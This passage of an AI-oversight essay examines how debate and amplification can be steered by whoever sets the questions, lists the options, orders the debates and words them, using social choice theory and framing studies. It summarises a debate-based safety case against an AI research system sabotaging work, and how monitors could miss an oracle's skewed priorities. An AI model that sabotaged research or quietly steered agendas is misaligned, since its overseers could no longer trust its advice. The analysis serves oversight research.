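GPT-5 usually found a recipe that worked and kept using it. It was right 87% of the time on potions it chose, more than twice as often as people, but only 22% of the time when someone else chose them. Its median test score was 17%, what a player would get by knowing one recipe out of six. This small example shows why accuracy on chosen questions is a poor guide to accuracy on the rest.

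Asking the models to reason step by step didn't make GPT-5 explore more. It repeated its previous choice 98% of the time, while Gemini's repetition rate fell to 30%. Telling GPT-5 to act like the student participants made little difference either. The results were broadly similar when acrobatic moves or invented words replaced the potions.

Gemini learned nearly every recipe, so not all models are this narrow. The five models are also well behind current ones, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment. Testing the newer GPT-5.4 on the same screen the human participants used did not change the overall conclusions. But choosing among six potions is very different from deciding what a city council should discuss, and Molinaro and colleagues say their findings still need testing in real settings.

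### Taste or value error

Neither study shows that a model made a value error. Repeating a recipe that works is a reasonable way to play if nobody has mentioned a test, and it harms no one. Molinaro and colleagues point out that matching human choices isn't always desirable, since a model that differs from people may sometimes have better priorities than they do.

Suppose one model prefers to study wetlands and another prefers crops. If the people they work for would be content with either, the difference is a matter of taste. A model's choice is a value error only if it conflicts with a standard those people hold, or would hold after thinking about it. The city would not regard a choice about care-home residents as a matter of taste, because it thinks their pain counts as much as anyone else's.

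A researcher could test for this by writing pairs of questions that differ only in who is affected. One question might be about untreated pain among 500 people who can complain, and the other about the same pain among 500 people who can't, with equal costs and equally good evidence. If a model kept ranking the second question lower, and the city could see no good reason for it, that would be fairly strong evidence of a value error. Fujimura and Molinaro and colleagues didn't run such a test or study whose interests a model neglects.

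A difference in taste can still matter if one model chooses the questions for many institutions. The institutions might all neglect the same subjects, even though none would object to its own list. If each institution had its own group of people choose the questions, the gaps would be more likely to differ.

### What a debate guarantee covers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has worked out in some detail what debate would have to achieve before a developer could rely on it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, also co-wrote the original debate proposal. The paper considers a hypothetical system that does AI research inside a company, and focuses mainly on the danger that it might sabotage the work, for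 instance by producing false results. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong version of the safety case with current techniques.

The argument has four steps:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the fraction of wrong answers below a limit, ε.
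4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

In simplified form, the guarantee from the first three steps is

Pr(the answer to q is wrong) ≤ ε, for a question q drawn from D,

where D is the distribution of questions that the system receives. If ε is 1% and developers ask 1,000 questions, they should expect no more than ten wrong answers. This would be just as true if all 1,000 questions were about making models faster and none were about making them safer. The guarantee is about the answers to questions from D, whatever D happens to contain.

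Buhl and colleagues restrict D to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, such as how a program that operates a computer should store its context, and exclude any that involve value judgments. They chose this area because they expect people to have less systematic bias there. They think moral and emotional bias is probably less common in AI research, though they still expect faulty reasoning. Random mistakes by human judges should cancel out during training, but a shared bias would teach the model the wrong thing. Developers can measure such a bias in mathematics by comparing judgments with known answers, but for questions that nobody can check, they can only look for biases they already know about. The restriction also supports the fourth step, which requires a setting where a few mistakes can do only limited damage.

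This is a sensible way to make a hard problem smaller, but one of the system's two copies has some influence over which questions the other receives. The first copy, the agent, works on a question from the developers in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The second, the oracle, can't run code, but it helps the developers brainstorm, design and prioritise research directions.

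Some questions about priorities are empirical, such as which of two experiments is more likely to reduce a model's error rate, and a debate might reveal the correct answer. But whether to work on error rates or on some other problem depends partly on how much each one matters, which is a value judgment. The developers would monitor the oracle's conversations to keep questions within scope, but they might not notice a value judgment inside an ordinary recommendation to run one experiment before another. Buhl and colleagues also mention a separate problem with such recommendations, that research taste and plans may be hard to defend by step-by-step argument.

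They acknowledge that the oracle needs its own safety argument. They expect the first three steps to carry over almost unchanged, while the fourth would have to address dangers such as persuasion, misleading advice and excessive reliance on the system. Skewed priorities could count as misleading advice, but the sketch doesn't discuss an oracle that sincerely gives some problems too little weight. For example, an oracle that gave too little weight to harms that take years to appear could keep recommending experiments with quick results without ever saying anything false, and every resulting paper might be accurate.

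The safeguards on the agent would do little about this. Developers reset the data centre after each run so that small errors can't build up, but a reset doesn't change the oracle's priorities or the research plan they have already adopted. The final paper is debated repeatedly on questions such as whether it contains untrue claims and whether it is informative "relative to the original question", which takes the original question for granted. Buhl and colleagues note that these debates might miss poor framing, or several errors that are harmless individually but harmful together. They suggest also debating the agent's actions along the way, and say that other methods may be needed. More generally, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict doesn't by itself control what else a debate conveys to the judge.

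In the comments on UK AISI's online version of the sketch, one reader worried that the system would ask its human judges kinds of question they had never considered. Irving replied that his team was looking for debate rules that signal uncertainty when the questions move too far from those people usually answer well. Such rules could help with strange questions, but they would give no warning if a model kept to familiar questions and left out something important.

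Another commenter distinguished questions whose true answers take a lot of work to find from questions with no true answer, where people can only deliberate about what they want. The commenter put ethics in the second group and thought that choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation could waste most of the value of the future, but considered this a separate problem from making debate work. Researchers can reasonably work on the two problems separately, but a developer who asks the oracle what to study next will often get an answer that mixes judgments about what is true with judgments about what people want.

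## How options are listed, ordered and worded

Once the council has chosen a question worth its time, someone still has to list the options, decide the order of debate and word each option. Each of these steps can change which option wins, even if the debaters argue well and the judges make no mistakes.

### A list of two

Whether a debate can correct a value error like the one in the budget example depends on its size. On the earlier figures, home visits are worth 10, shorter waits for surgery 7 and the booking website 4. Suppose that only people with dementia benefit from the home visits, that the model multiplies any benefit to them by a weight w, and that it shortlists the two highest-scoring projects.

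If w is 0.5, home visits score 5 and rank second, behind surgery. The model predicts that surgery will win the debate, but the official gives people with dementia their full weight and funds home visits instead. If w is 0.3, home visits score 3, the website ranks second, and the official never hears about home visits. The debate therefore corrects the model's error if w is above 0.4 but not if it is below, so the larger errors go uncorrected.

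The threshold depends on the other projects. If the city could also fund a project worth 6.5, home visits would need a weight above 0.65 to reach a shortlist of two. With a shortlist of three, the threshold would again be 0.4.

A shortlist can also make an option win by giving it a weak rival. Suppose a city has n projects and an official who always recognises the better of two. The kth best project beats a rival chosen at random with probability

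(n − k) / (n − 1),

because n − k of the n − 1 possible rivals are worse. The fifth best of ten projects would win 56% of the time. If the question setter chooses the rival, every project except the worst can win a correctly judged debate.

A decoy is an option that has little chance of winning but makes another option look good. People who want a particular result may include one deliberately. A sincere model could include one by accident, for example if it already believes that surgery is the right choice and makes little effort to find a good alternative because it expects any alternative to lose. The decoy's defender may still argue as well as anyone could. The official might notice that the debate was very one-sided, but debates are also one-sided when the winner really is excellent.

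Doing nothing can also be a weak alternative. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending. A setter proposes a budget, and voters can only accept it or fall back on the status quo, which might be last year's budget or no spending at all. A voter who wants to spend €5 million, and dislikes going over that amount as much as going under it, will accept a budget of almost €6 million if the fallback is last year's €4 million, and almost €10 million if the fallback is zero.

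Romer and Rosenthal note that the law generally determines the fallback, so the setter can't change it. But a model that writes a two-option question sets both the proposal and the alternative. If the options are to fund shorter waits for surgery or leave the money unspent, the funding will almost certainly win.

### Three options and three officials

Listing more options reduces omissions, but a debate between two models still compares only two at a time. With three options, the simplest procedure is to debate two of them and then debate the winner against the third.

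Suppose three officials vote after each debate and the majority decides. A, B and C are again the website, surgery and home visits, but this time the officials disagree about what matters, so the earlier values don't apply:

- The first official ranks them A > B > C.
- The second ranks them B > C > A.
- The third ranks them C > A > B.

The first and third officials prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, in which every option loses to another by two votes to one.

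| First debate | Winner | Second debate | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option introduced last will win. Every verdict in the table is correct in that it matches what most of the officials prefer. But in the first row, the officials fund home visits even though two of the three would rather fund surgery. They never find this out because surgery has already lost to the website and is never debated against home visits.

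Holding that missing debate would reveal the cycle. It wouldn't tell the officials which project to fund, but they would know that their result depended on the order of the debates. This precaution takes one extra debate for three options and more for longer lists. Ten options need nine debates if each winner meets the next option, and 45 if every option meets every other.

Cycles like this would be fairly rare if officials ranked the options at random. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three officials can have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. Real officials' rankings aren't random, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

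If one option beats each of the others, no cycle arises and that option wins wherever it comes in the order. In the budget example, a single official had a consistent ranking, so the order of the debates would not have mattered.

### The same cycle in one judge

A single judge can also have cyclic preferences, so the problem can still arise in most debate experiments, which use one judge at a time. Suppose the official compares the three projects on three criteria.

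| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of residents reached | Website | Surgery | Home visits |
| Pain relieved | Surgery | Home visits | Website |
| How soon it could start | Home visits | Website | Surgery |

After each debate, the official chooses the project that wins on more criteria. The website beats surgery on reach and speed, surgery beats home visits on reach and pain, and home visits beat the website on pain and speed. Each criterion now works like the vote of one of the three officials, so the project the model saves until last wins again.

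Debate may encourage this kind of judging, since each debater can list the criteria on which its option does better. An official who instead gave each project one overall score would avoid cycles, because any three numbers can be put in order. The official would then have to decide how much reach matters compared with pain, which is harder but probably unavoidable.

Economists have long known that people's choices can be inconsistent in this way. Preferences are transitive if someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, partly from experiments, that utility theory can't describe many people's economic preferences even approximately, because it requires them to be transitive.

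There are reasons to expect the damage to be limited, though. Field and Grofman (1990), in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, modelled a person as having several perspectives, each with its own ideal point in a space of possible policies. The person prefers whichever option is closer to most of these points. Field and Grofman then constructed a circle whose radius, r, is zero if the person has only one ideal point. If option x is at distance dₓ from the circle's centre and option y is at distance d_y, the person must prefer x whenever

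dₓ + 2r < d_y.

So a person can be inconsistent about options that are roughly equally far from the centre, but not when one is much closer than the other. Field and Grofman compare this to tennis, where nobody expects the hundredth-ranked player to beat the top-ranked one. They expect r to be small for most people, but didn't measure it.

AI judges also have preference cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found intransitive results when models ranked texts by comparing them in pairs. GPT-4o had fewer than the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the models to reason step by step made their comparisons more accurate but also made them intransitive more often. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) looked for the same problem in judges that compared the answers of three models. According to *Who can we trust?* (2026), other researchers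 have found cycles in model judges and tried to reduce them by combining probabilities or rankings. All of these judges compared pieces of writing, so it is unclear how often a current model would have a cycle when comparing policies.

### How far an agenda can lead

When three options form a cycle, the order of the debates can produce three different results. With many options, it may be able to produce almost any result. McKelvey (1976) proved this in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* for policies that vary in at least two ways, such as spending on surgery and spending on home visits.

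Each policy is then a point on a plane. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. Suppose that no policy is unbeaten, meaning that for every policy there is another one that a majority prefers. Then for any two policies x and y, there is a finite sequence

x = p₀, p₁, p₂, …, pₖ = y

in which a majority prefers each policy to the one before it. Someone who controls the agenda could start with x and reach y through a series of majority votes, with every voter voting honestly. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to a much wider range of preferences and to virtually all pairs of policies. The last policy can even be one that every voter likes less than some other available policy.

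The theorem needs at least two dimensions. If voters disagree only about how much to spend, and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, then the middle voter's ideal amount beats every other. Everyone who wants to spend more will join the middle voter in rejecting a smaller amount, and everyone who wants to spend less will join in rejecting a larger one. In two dimensions, there is almost never an unbeaten policy. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) explain in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* that such a policy must lie on every median line, meaning every line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side.

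But Feld and colleagues also think that people have read too much into the theorem. To exploit it, the agenda setter would need to know every voter's preferences, and voters would have to act on even the slightest preference for one policy over another. The setter might also need a very long agenda, with proposals that jump back and forth between extremes. In most cases, majority votes tend to pull policy towards the centre of voters' opinions, and moving it outwards is hard. If the final vote must be on whether to keep the status quo, the setter can only achieve something that a majority prefers to it.

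The evidence from committees is mixed. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, became interested in the subject partly because they belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet. Earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly, and the club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded from their research that controlling the agenda alone can be enough to control a group's decision in some circumstances, but they didn't yet know how wide the range of circumstances was or exactly why it worked.

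Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, reported experiments with committees whose members had relatively fixed preferences. When there was an unbeaten option, predicting that the committee would choose it was more accurate than using the other theories they tested. When there was none, the results were still more predictable than some of the theory had suggested.

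Voters might protect themselves by looking ahead. In the three-official example, someone who hates the likely final winner could vote in the first debate for whichever option would beat it later. Feld and colleagues report that this restricts the setter a good deal if the setter must announce the whole agenda in advance. But *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who makes one proposal at a time and adapts each to the votes so far. Under a condition that holds in many realistic settings, the setter gets their favourite outcome in every equilibrium, even though the voters look ahead and the setter can't commit to future proposals. So it may matter quite a lot whether a model publishes its list of debates at the start or chooses each one after seeing the last verdict.

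A sincere model isn't trying to reach a particular result, so it would have no reason to plan a path like McKelvey's. It could still affect the result through an ordinary habit, such as dealing with minor matters first. If it wrongly thinks home visits are minor, it will debate them first, and they can't win, because in a cycle of three options neither option in the first debate can win.

### The same choice in different words

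Even with a good list and no cycle, people may choose differently when the same options are described in another way. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) demonstrated this framing effect. In its best-known example, a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Most people preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to a gamble on saving everyone. When the certain programme was described as one in which 400 would die, most people preferred the gamble, although the outcomes were the same.

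Language models can be very sensitive to wording too. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which everyone chooses A or B, and described the same rules in two ways. The first wording began with the individual: choose A and you will survive, but choose B and you will die if less than 50% of people choose it. The second began with the group: if more than 50% choose A, those who chose B will die, and if more than 50% choose B, everyone will survive.

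Each model answered each wording 20 times, giving 3,280 responses in total. Models chose B 4.3% of the time with the first wording and 68.8% of the time with the second. All 11 model families chose B more often with the second wording, but the size of the increase varied widely. Mistral's models went from 0% to 100%, while DeepSeek's went from 25% to 35%.

Wang and Zhang describe the two wordings as logically equivalent. They nearly are, but the second doesn't cover an exact tie, and it leaves readers to work out that A is always safe. Some of the change may therefore come from models failing to infer that A is safe. Still, a question setter could easily write either version without noticing the difference. Neither answer is plainly wrong, since everyone survives if all choose A or all choose B. A city that used these models as advisers would get opposite recommendations from the two versions.

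Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested a smaller change, adding the word "not". They gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has the chance to rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with one of two statements, either that he should rob the store or that he should not. Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with the second statement as support for the robbery.

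On this measure, adding "not" raised support for the proposed actions from 24% to 77% among four small open-weight models (which anyone can download) and from 25% to 34% among eight American commercial models. But support fell from 37% to 21% among four models from Chinese developers.

The jump to 77% exaggerates the effect of adding "not". The small models agreed with about a quarter of the statements whether or not they contained "not", so they seem to have tended to disagree with either wording. Elkins and Chun also had two people read a sample of 198 responses. Of the 102 that the measure had counted as support, 39 (38%) did not support the action, and in 25 of these the model's reasoning was against it. From the human readings, Elkins and Chun estimated support at 34% without "not" and 26% with it, a much smaller change.

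Larger commercial models can also be inconsistent on particular questions. Among the American models, measured support for the robbery rose from 40% to 98%. The largest difference between wordings was 57% smaller for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 than for the ordinary version.

Elkins and Chun also tried GPT-4o mini in place of the human readers. It was good at recognising support and opposition, but it never labelled a response as uncertain or as a refusal to answer. A similar model acting as judge might turn "it depends" into a verdict for one side.

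A model with a value error is perhaps more likely to change the emphasis of a question than to add "not". *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rewrote about 24,000 moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to stress different aspects of the same facts. The three small open-weight models it tested changed 28.6% of their decisions on average. Stressing different values had the greatest effect, changing 36–47% of decisions. Ordinary paraphrases changed 18–22% in the same comparison, so a fair part of this effect was general instability. More vivid language changed no more decisions than paraphrasing did.

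The facts may not always have stayed the same. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", which omits the harm. But this is quite a realistic way for a value error to enter a question, because a model that gives a harm little weight may leave it out of a description that it sincerely treats as complete.

### Presuppositions that both debaters inherit

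A question can also take something for granted. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) built a test of 54,756 questions from 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain and asks which office to name in the claim, since the local shop has closed. Experts classed this as a question about courts. The researchers asked models about it in many ways, including whether, given the person's dissatisfaction with the shop, it was a consumer question.

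Nine open-weight models answered the legal, medical and financial questions. On multiple-choice questions with neutral wording, they were right 55–62% of the time. Wordings that favoured the right answer raised this to 70–90%. The results for misleading wordings depended on where the misleading part was:

| What was misleading | Range of accuracy across the nine models |
|---|---|
| The question named a wrong answer | 28–61% |
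| A neutral question came with a misleading reason | 67–85% |
| Both | 35–59% |

Naming a wrong answer in the question did far more harm than giving a misleading reason. The models could give only very short answers, without reasoning first, and current models are much stronger. Within each family, larger models were also more consistent when the wording favoured a wrong answer. But the pattern is relevant to debate because an assigned-side question names its options. If it names both A and B, any advantage from being named may cancel out between them, but neither the judge nor the debaters get a similar reminder of an unnamed option C.

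A presupposition can have the same effect on a whole set of options. Suppose many patients in the city miss their appointments, and the model asks whether the city should fine them or take a deposit when they book. The question presupposes that patients should pay. Many of them have dementia and forget their appointments, and a phone call to a relative would help far more than either charge. The model gives these patients too little weight, so it attributes missed appointments to carelessness.

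One copy of the model now argues that a deposit works better because people pay before they can forget. The other replies that a deposit will discourage poorer patients from booking at all, while a fine affects only those who fail to come. Both arguments may be sound. Either debater could mention that people with dementia would lose money for forgetting, but it would gain little, because an objection to charging patients counts against both deposits and fines.

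To see this more exactly, let v(x) be the true value of an option and u(x) its value in the judge's eyes. Suppose the presupposition makes every kind of charge look better by the same amount, g. Then

u(deposit) − u(fine) = [v(deposit) + g] − [v(fine) + g] = v(deposit) − v(fine).

The presupposition adds g to the apparent value of both charges, so the judge can still choose correctly between them however large g is. It does not cancel out when the judge compares a charge with phone calls, because g is added only to the charge. For example, suppose a deposit is worth 3, a fine 2 and phone calls 5, and g is 4. The deposit appears to be worth 7 and the fine 6, so the judge correctly picks the deposit over the fine. But the city now believes that the deposit is worth 7, and therefore better than phone calls, when it is really worth 3.

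### Do competing descriptions solve the problem?

There is a good argument that debate should protect judges from framing effects. In a typical framing experiment, each person sees only one description, but in politics people usually hear opponents describe the same issue in different ways. Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) and Sniderman and Theriault's *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004) found that framing effects shrink when people encounter competing frames. If so, single-description experiments exaggerate the problem, and a debate between two opponents is close to the ideal remedy.

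A similar remedy can work in language models. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) studied questions about stereotypes, such as whether men are more rational than women or women are more emotional than men. On one benchmark, negative wordings produced about twice as much bias as positive ones. The researchers then had each model consider the opposite wording, write guidelines for a fair answer and revise its first response. Across eight models, this reduced the difference between wordings by 92% and overall bias by 93%.

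Hwang and colleagues found that several simpler remedies, including changes to the instructions, made their models more sensitive to framing. The success of Lim and colleagues may depend on showing the model a specific alternative wording. Their benchmark also offered "Unknown" as an answer, and it was correct for every question they used. A judge in an assigned-side debate usually cannot choose "Unknown".

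Whether the benefit carries over to assigned-side debate depends on whom the wording favours. Suppose the model asks whether the city should end painful waits for surgery or build a booking website. The word "painful" favours the surgery option, so the website's defender has a good reason to challenge it, perhaps by pointing out that many of the waits are for painless conditions. The judge then hears two competing descriptions, much as people do in politics. The original wording may keep some advantage, because the judge may take the question's wording as neutral. But the research on competing frames gives a decent reason to expect debate to help here.

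When the options are a fine and a deposit, neither debater has the same reason to object. The judge hears competing descriptions of the two, but both assume that patients should pay. In the political case, somebody opposed to charging patients could join the argument and describe missed appointments as a problem of care, but a debate with assigned sides has no place for that person.

The studies of language models above tested models answering questions on their own, so they don't show how much of a framing effect survives a debate. A researcher could measure this by writing two versions of each question and holding debates on both. Some pairs of versions should differ in which option they favour, and others in an assumption that both options share. If competing descriptions protect the judge only when a debater has a reason to supply them, debate should reduce the differences between judges'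 answers in the first group. In the second group, judges would probably choose between the options just as well under either version, so the researcher would also have to ask the judges whether they would rather have neither option.

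## Splitting a task into sub-questions

Even a well-worded question with a good list of options may be too large to settle in one debate. For example, finding the health project that would do the most good involves questions about costs, staffing and medical evidence, among other things. Recursive debate and amplification both answer smaller questions and combine the answers, so someone has to choose those questions.

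### How the two methods divide a question

In recursive debate, one debater splits its claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to dispute. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, counting the primes up to a large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left and the judge checks whether it is prime.

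To illustrate amplification, Christiano and colleagues describe how a person might split up the choice between two designs for a public transit system. The first sub-questions are how useful each design is, what it costs and what could go wrong. Each of these splits further. For example, the question about usefulness leads to one about which groups of users a design would serve badly.

Nobody can prove that a list of sub-questions about a transit system is complete, the way they can prove that two halves cover a range of numbers. Christiano and colleagues don't think the list has to be complete, because the sub-answers only need to improve on what the model could do alone. But they point out that when there is no outside measure of a good answer, the decomposition can define the task. A missing sub-question then changes what the model learns to do. The omission may also be hard to find later,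 because the trained model answers directly and no longer needs the sub-questions.

Their experiments couldn't reveal this problem. They used five algorithmic tasks, and the researchers wrote all the decompositions by hand. One task was to add up a function's values over every string of six 0s and 1s that fits a pattern with gaps. Its decomposition fills the first gap with 0, then with 1, and adds the two results, which covers every case. The researchers say the experiments don't show whether people can decompose real tasks.

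### A sub-question that nobody asks

Suppose the city's model includes all three projects in its list of options this time. As before, the booking website is worth 4, shorter waits for surgery 7, and home visits 10, of which 8 goes to people with dementia and 2 to their relatives. The projects cost the same, so the model splits the city's question into two parts: whether each project is feasible, and how much patients and relatives say it would help them. To answer the second part, the city sends out a long questionnaire, which people with dementia can't complete.

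All three projects are feasible, and in the survey the website scored 4, surgery 7 and home visits 2, so the city funds surgery. The staff ran the survey properly, and a debate about its results would confirm them. The model could have included a sub-question about how much each project would help people who can't fill in a questionnaire, but it gives those people too little weight and so rated the question as unimportant.

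The menu loss is now zero because home visits were on the menu. The city still loses 3, as it did when the model left home visits off, although nobody has answered a sub-question wrongly.

An omission doesn't always change the decision. Surgery leads home visits by 7 − 2 = 5 on the benefits the survey measured, so the benefits it missed had to be worth more than 5 to reverse the result. A city might therefore look hardest for missing sub-questions when the result is close, although it wasn't close here.

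Adding a sub-question about which groups each project would serve badly, like the one in the transit example, might help. But if the same model answers it, the model may list people who live far from a hospital and people who dislike websites, and again leave out people with dementia.

### Counting one consideration twice

A model can also ask about everything that matters but give some of it the wrong weight. It doesn't have to state any weights to do this. Suppose it scores surgery and home visits out of 10 on two sub-questions and takes the average:

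| Sub-question | Surgery | Home visits |
|---|---|---|
| How much suffering would it relieve? | 6 | 10 |
| How strong is the evidence that it works? | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Home visits win on these two sub-questions. Suppose the model adds a third, about how many good studies support each project, and surgery again scores 8 and home visits 5. The averages become 7.3 for surgery and 6.7 for home visits, so surgery wins. The new sub-question is reasonable and the scores are accurate, but it mostly repeats the second one, so the strength of the evidence now counts for two-thirds of the total instead of half. A model that gives slightly too much weight to evidence could easily write such a list, and a judge who checks one score at a time would find nothing wrong with it.

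### A word that changes meaning

Two true sub-answers cannot be validly combined if they use the same word in different senses. Suppose the model asks how many dementia patients receive care from the city and gets 2,000. It then asks what share of patients are satisfied with their care and gets 90%. It concludes that about 200 patients are dissatisfied, too few to justify a new programme.

In the first answer, "patients" means everyone with a diagnosis, but in the second it means only the 400 with mild dementia who could answer a short telephone survey. Forty of those 400 were dissatisfied. Nobody knows how many of the other 1,600 were, so the total could be anything from 40 to 1,640.

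Debaters who discuss both answers together might notice the change, but in a recursive debate they examine one sub-claim at a time, and each holds up on its own. The model's value error makes the mistake more likely, because a model that seldom accounts for people who can't answer surveys may not distinguish the two groups.

### Combining the answers

The last step is to turn the sub-answers into an answer to the original question. Suppose a plan for home visits will work only if the city can hire enough nurses and enough families accept the visits. Each condition has a probability of 0.6, and they are independent. A judge who must answer yes or no will say yes to both, since each is more likely than not. If the rule is that two yeses make a yes, the city concludes that the plan will probably work. But the probability that both conditions hold is only

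0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

More conditions make this worse. Seven independent conditions that each have a probability of 0.9 will all hold only 48% of the time.

Asking judges for probabilities helps but isn't quite enough, because the conditions may not be independent. If hiring is easy exactly when families are willing, both conditions hold with probability 0.6. If the conditions coincide as rarely as possible, that probability is only 0.2. The two sub-answers are the same in both cases, so the combining rule must also account for how the conditions are related.

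Irving and colleagues described a version of this problem in 2018. If a debate concerns a process with some randomness in each step, a debater could choose outcomes that are each plausible but very improbable together. They thought debate could combine separate lines of evidence perfectly when the rule for combining them is as simple as addition, but weren't sure it would work in general.

The rule for combining answers to sub-questions can also contain a value error. For example, a city might ask a model whether care homes should sedate residents who wander at night. One sub-question is whether sedatives prevent falls, and another is whether the residents agreed to take them. The city may regard consent as a requirement, which rules out sedation without it. If the model instead averages the two answers, a large enough reduction in falls will outweigh the lack of consent. The city then gets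 a policy it would have rejected, even though both sub-questions were included and answered correctly.

### When judges accept the parts and reject the whole

Combining answers becomes harder when several people judge. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, begin with an example from law. A defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (p) and the defendant breached it (q). Three judges disagree:

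| | Contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The defendant is liable if the court votes on the two sub-questions, but not if it votes on the final question. Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority rejects "p and q". List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

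In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so each condition would pass by two votes to one. If they voted only on the conditions, they would buy a device that all three oppose.

Slavkovik (2016) notes in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* that, outside courts, people seem to prefer to talk until they agree. If they talked, the employees would soon discover that none of them wanted the device. But if an oversight system sends each sub-question to a different panel of judges, no panel considers the whole proposal, and nobody learns that everyone would have rejected it.

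List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can avoid the problem while meeting a few modest conditions. The rule must:

- work for any combination of individual judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are complete and logically consistent;
- treat everyone alike;
- decide each proposition using only people's judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition;
- produce group judgments that are also complete and consistent, and that include whatever follows from them.

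Two of the three judges accept p, two accept q, and two accept "not both p and q". A rule that treats all judges and all propositions alike must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting all three is contradictory. So is rejecting all three, because rejecting "not both p and q" means accepting "p and q", which contradicts rejecting p. The full theorem covers every group of two or more people whose agenda includes these propositions.

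A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. If it votes only on the sub-questions and deduces the final answer from them, it gives up the third, since it no longer votes on the final question. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) relaxes the first and shows that majority voting gives consistent results if people can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The three judges can't be lined up this way, because each disagrees with both of the others on some proposition and so would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

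Splitting a task is safer when its parts are unrelated. In *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (2016), Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic consider people who label two photographs, one possibly of Paris and the other possibly of Rome. Judgments about one photograph shouldn't affect the result for the other. The paper shows that several known voting rules always allow unrelated parts to be decided separately, but at least one does not. The parts of a budget decision are usually more closely related than the two photographs.

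### Adding and removing issues

The discursive dilemma also gives power to whoever chooses the sub-questions. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, imagines a central bank whose three board members vote on whether prices will rise. Only the first member thinks so, so the proposition fails. The chair could replace it with the propositions that the economy will grow and that growth would bring inflation. The first member accepts both, the second accepts only that growth would bring inflation, and the third accepts only that the economy will grow. Both pass two to one, and together they imply that prices will rise.

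Dietrich leaves open whether the chair wants higher interest rates or sincerely believes that inflation is coming. A model with no hidden goal could do the same thing because it tends to explain inflation through growth.

Dietrich shows that two conditions are central to preventing changes in the agenda from altering a group's decisions. The group must decide each proposition using only its members' judgments on that proposition, and it must respect anything that all its members' views imply, even if that isn't on the agenda. For almost every agenda, the only rule that meets both conditions is to let one person decide everything. He concludes that nearly all proposed voting rules are vulnerable to changes in the agenda, although to different degrees.

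*Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (2016) formally distinguishes changing a result by adding issues from changing it by deleting them, and treats finding a change that produces a desired result as a computational problem. If the problem is hard enough, it might deter someone from trying, but a sincere model can change the result without calculating anything. *Agenda manipulation-proofness, stalemates, and redundant elicitation in preference aggregation* (2022) distinguishes an agenda's content from its structure, such as the order of votes. When a group's preferences are transitive, which rules out voting cycles, the structure has almost no effect but the content can still matter.

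### Prover-estimator debate

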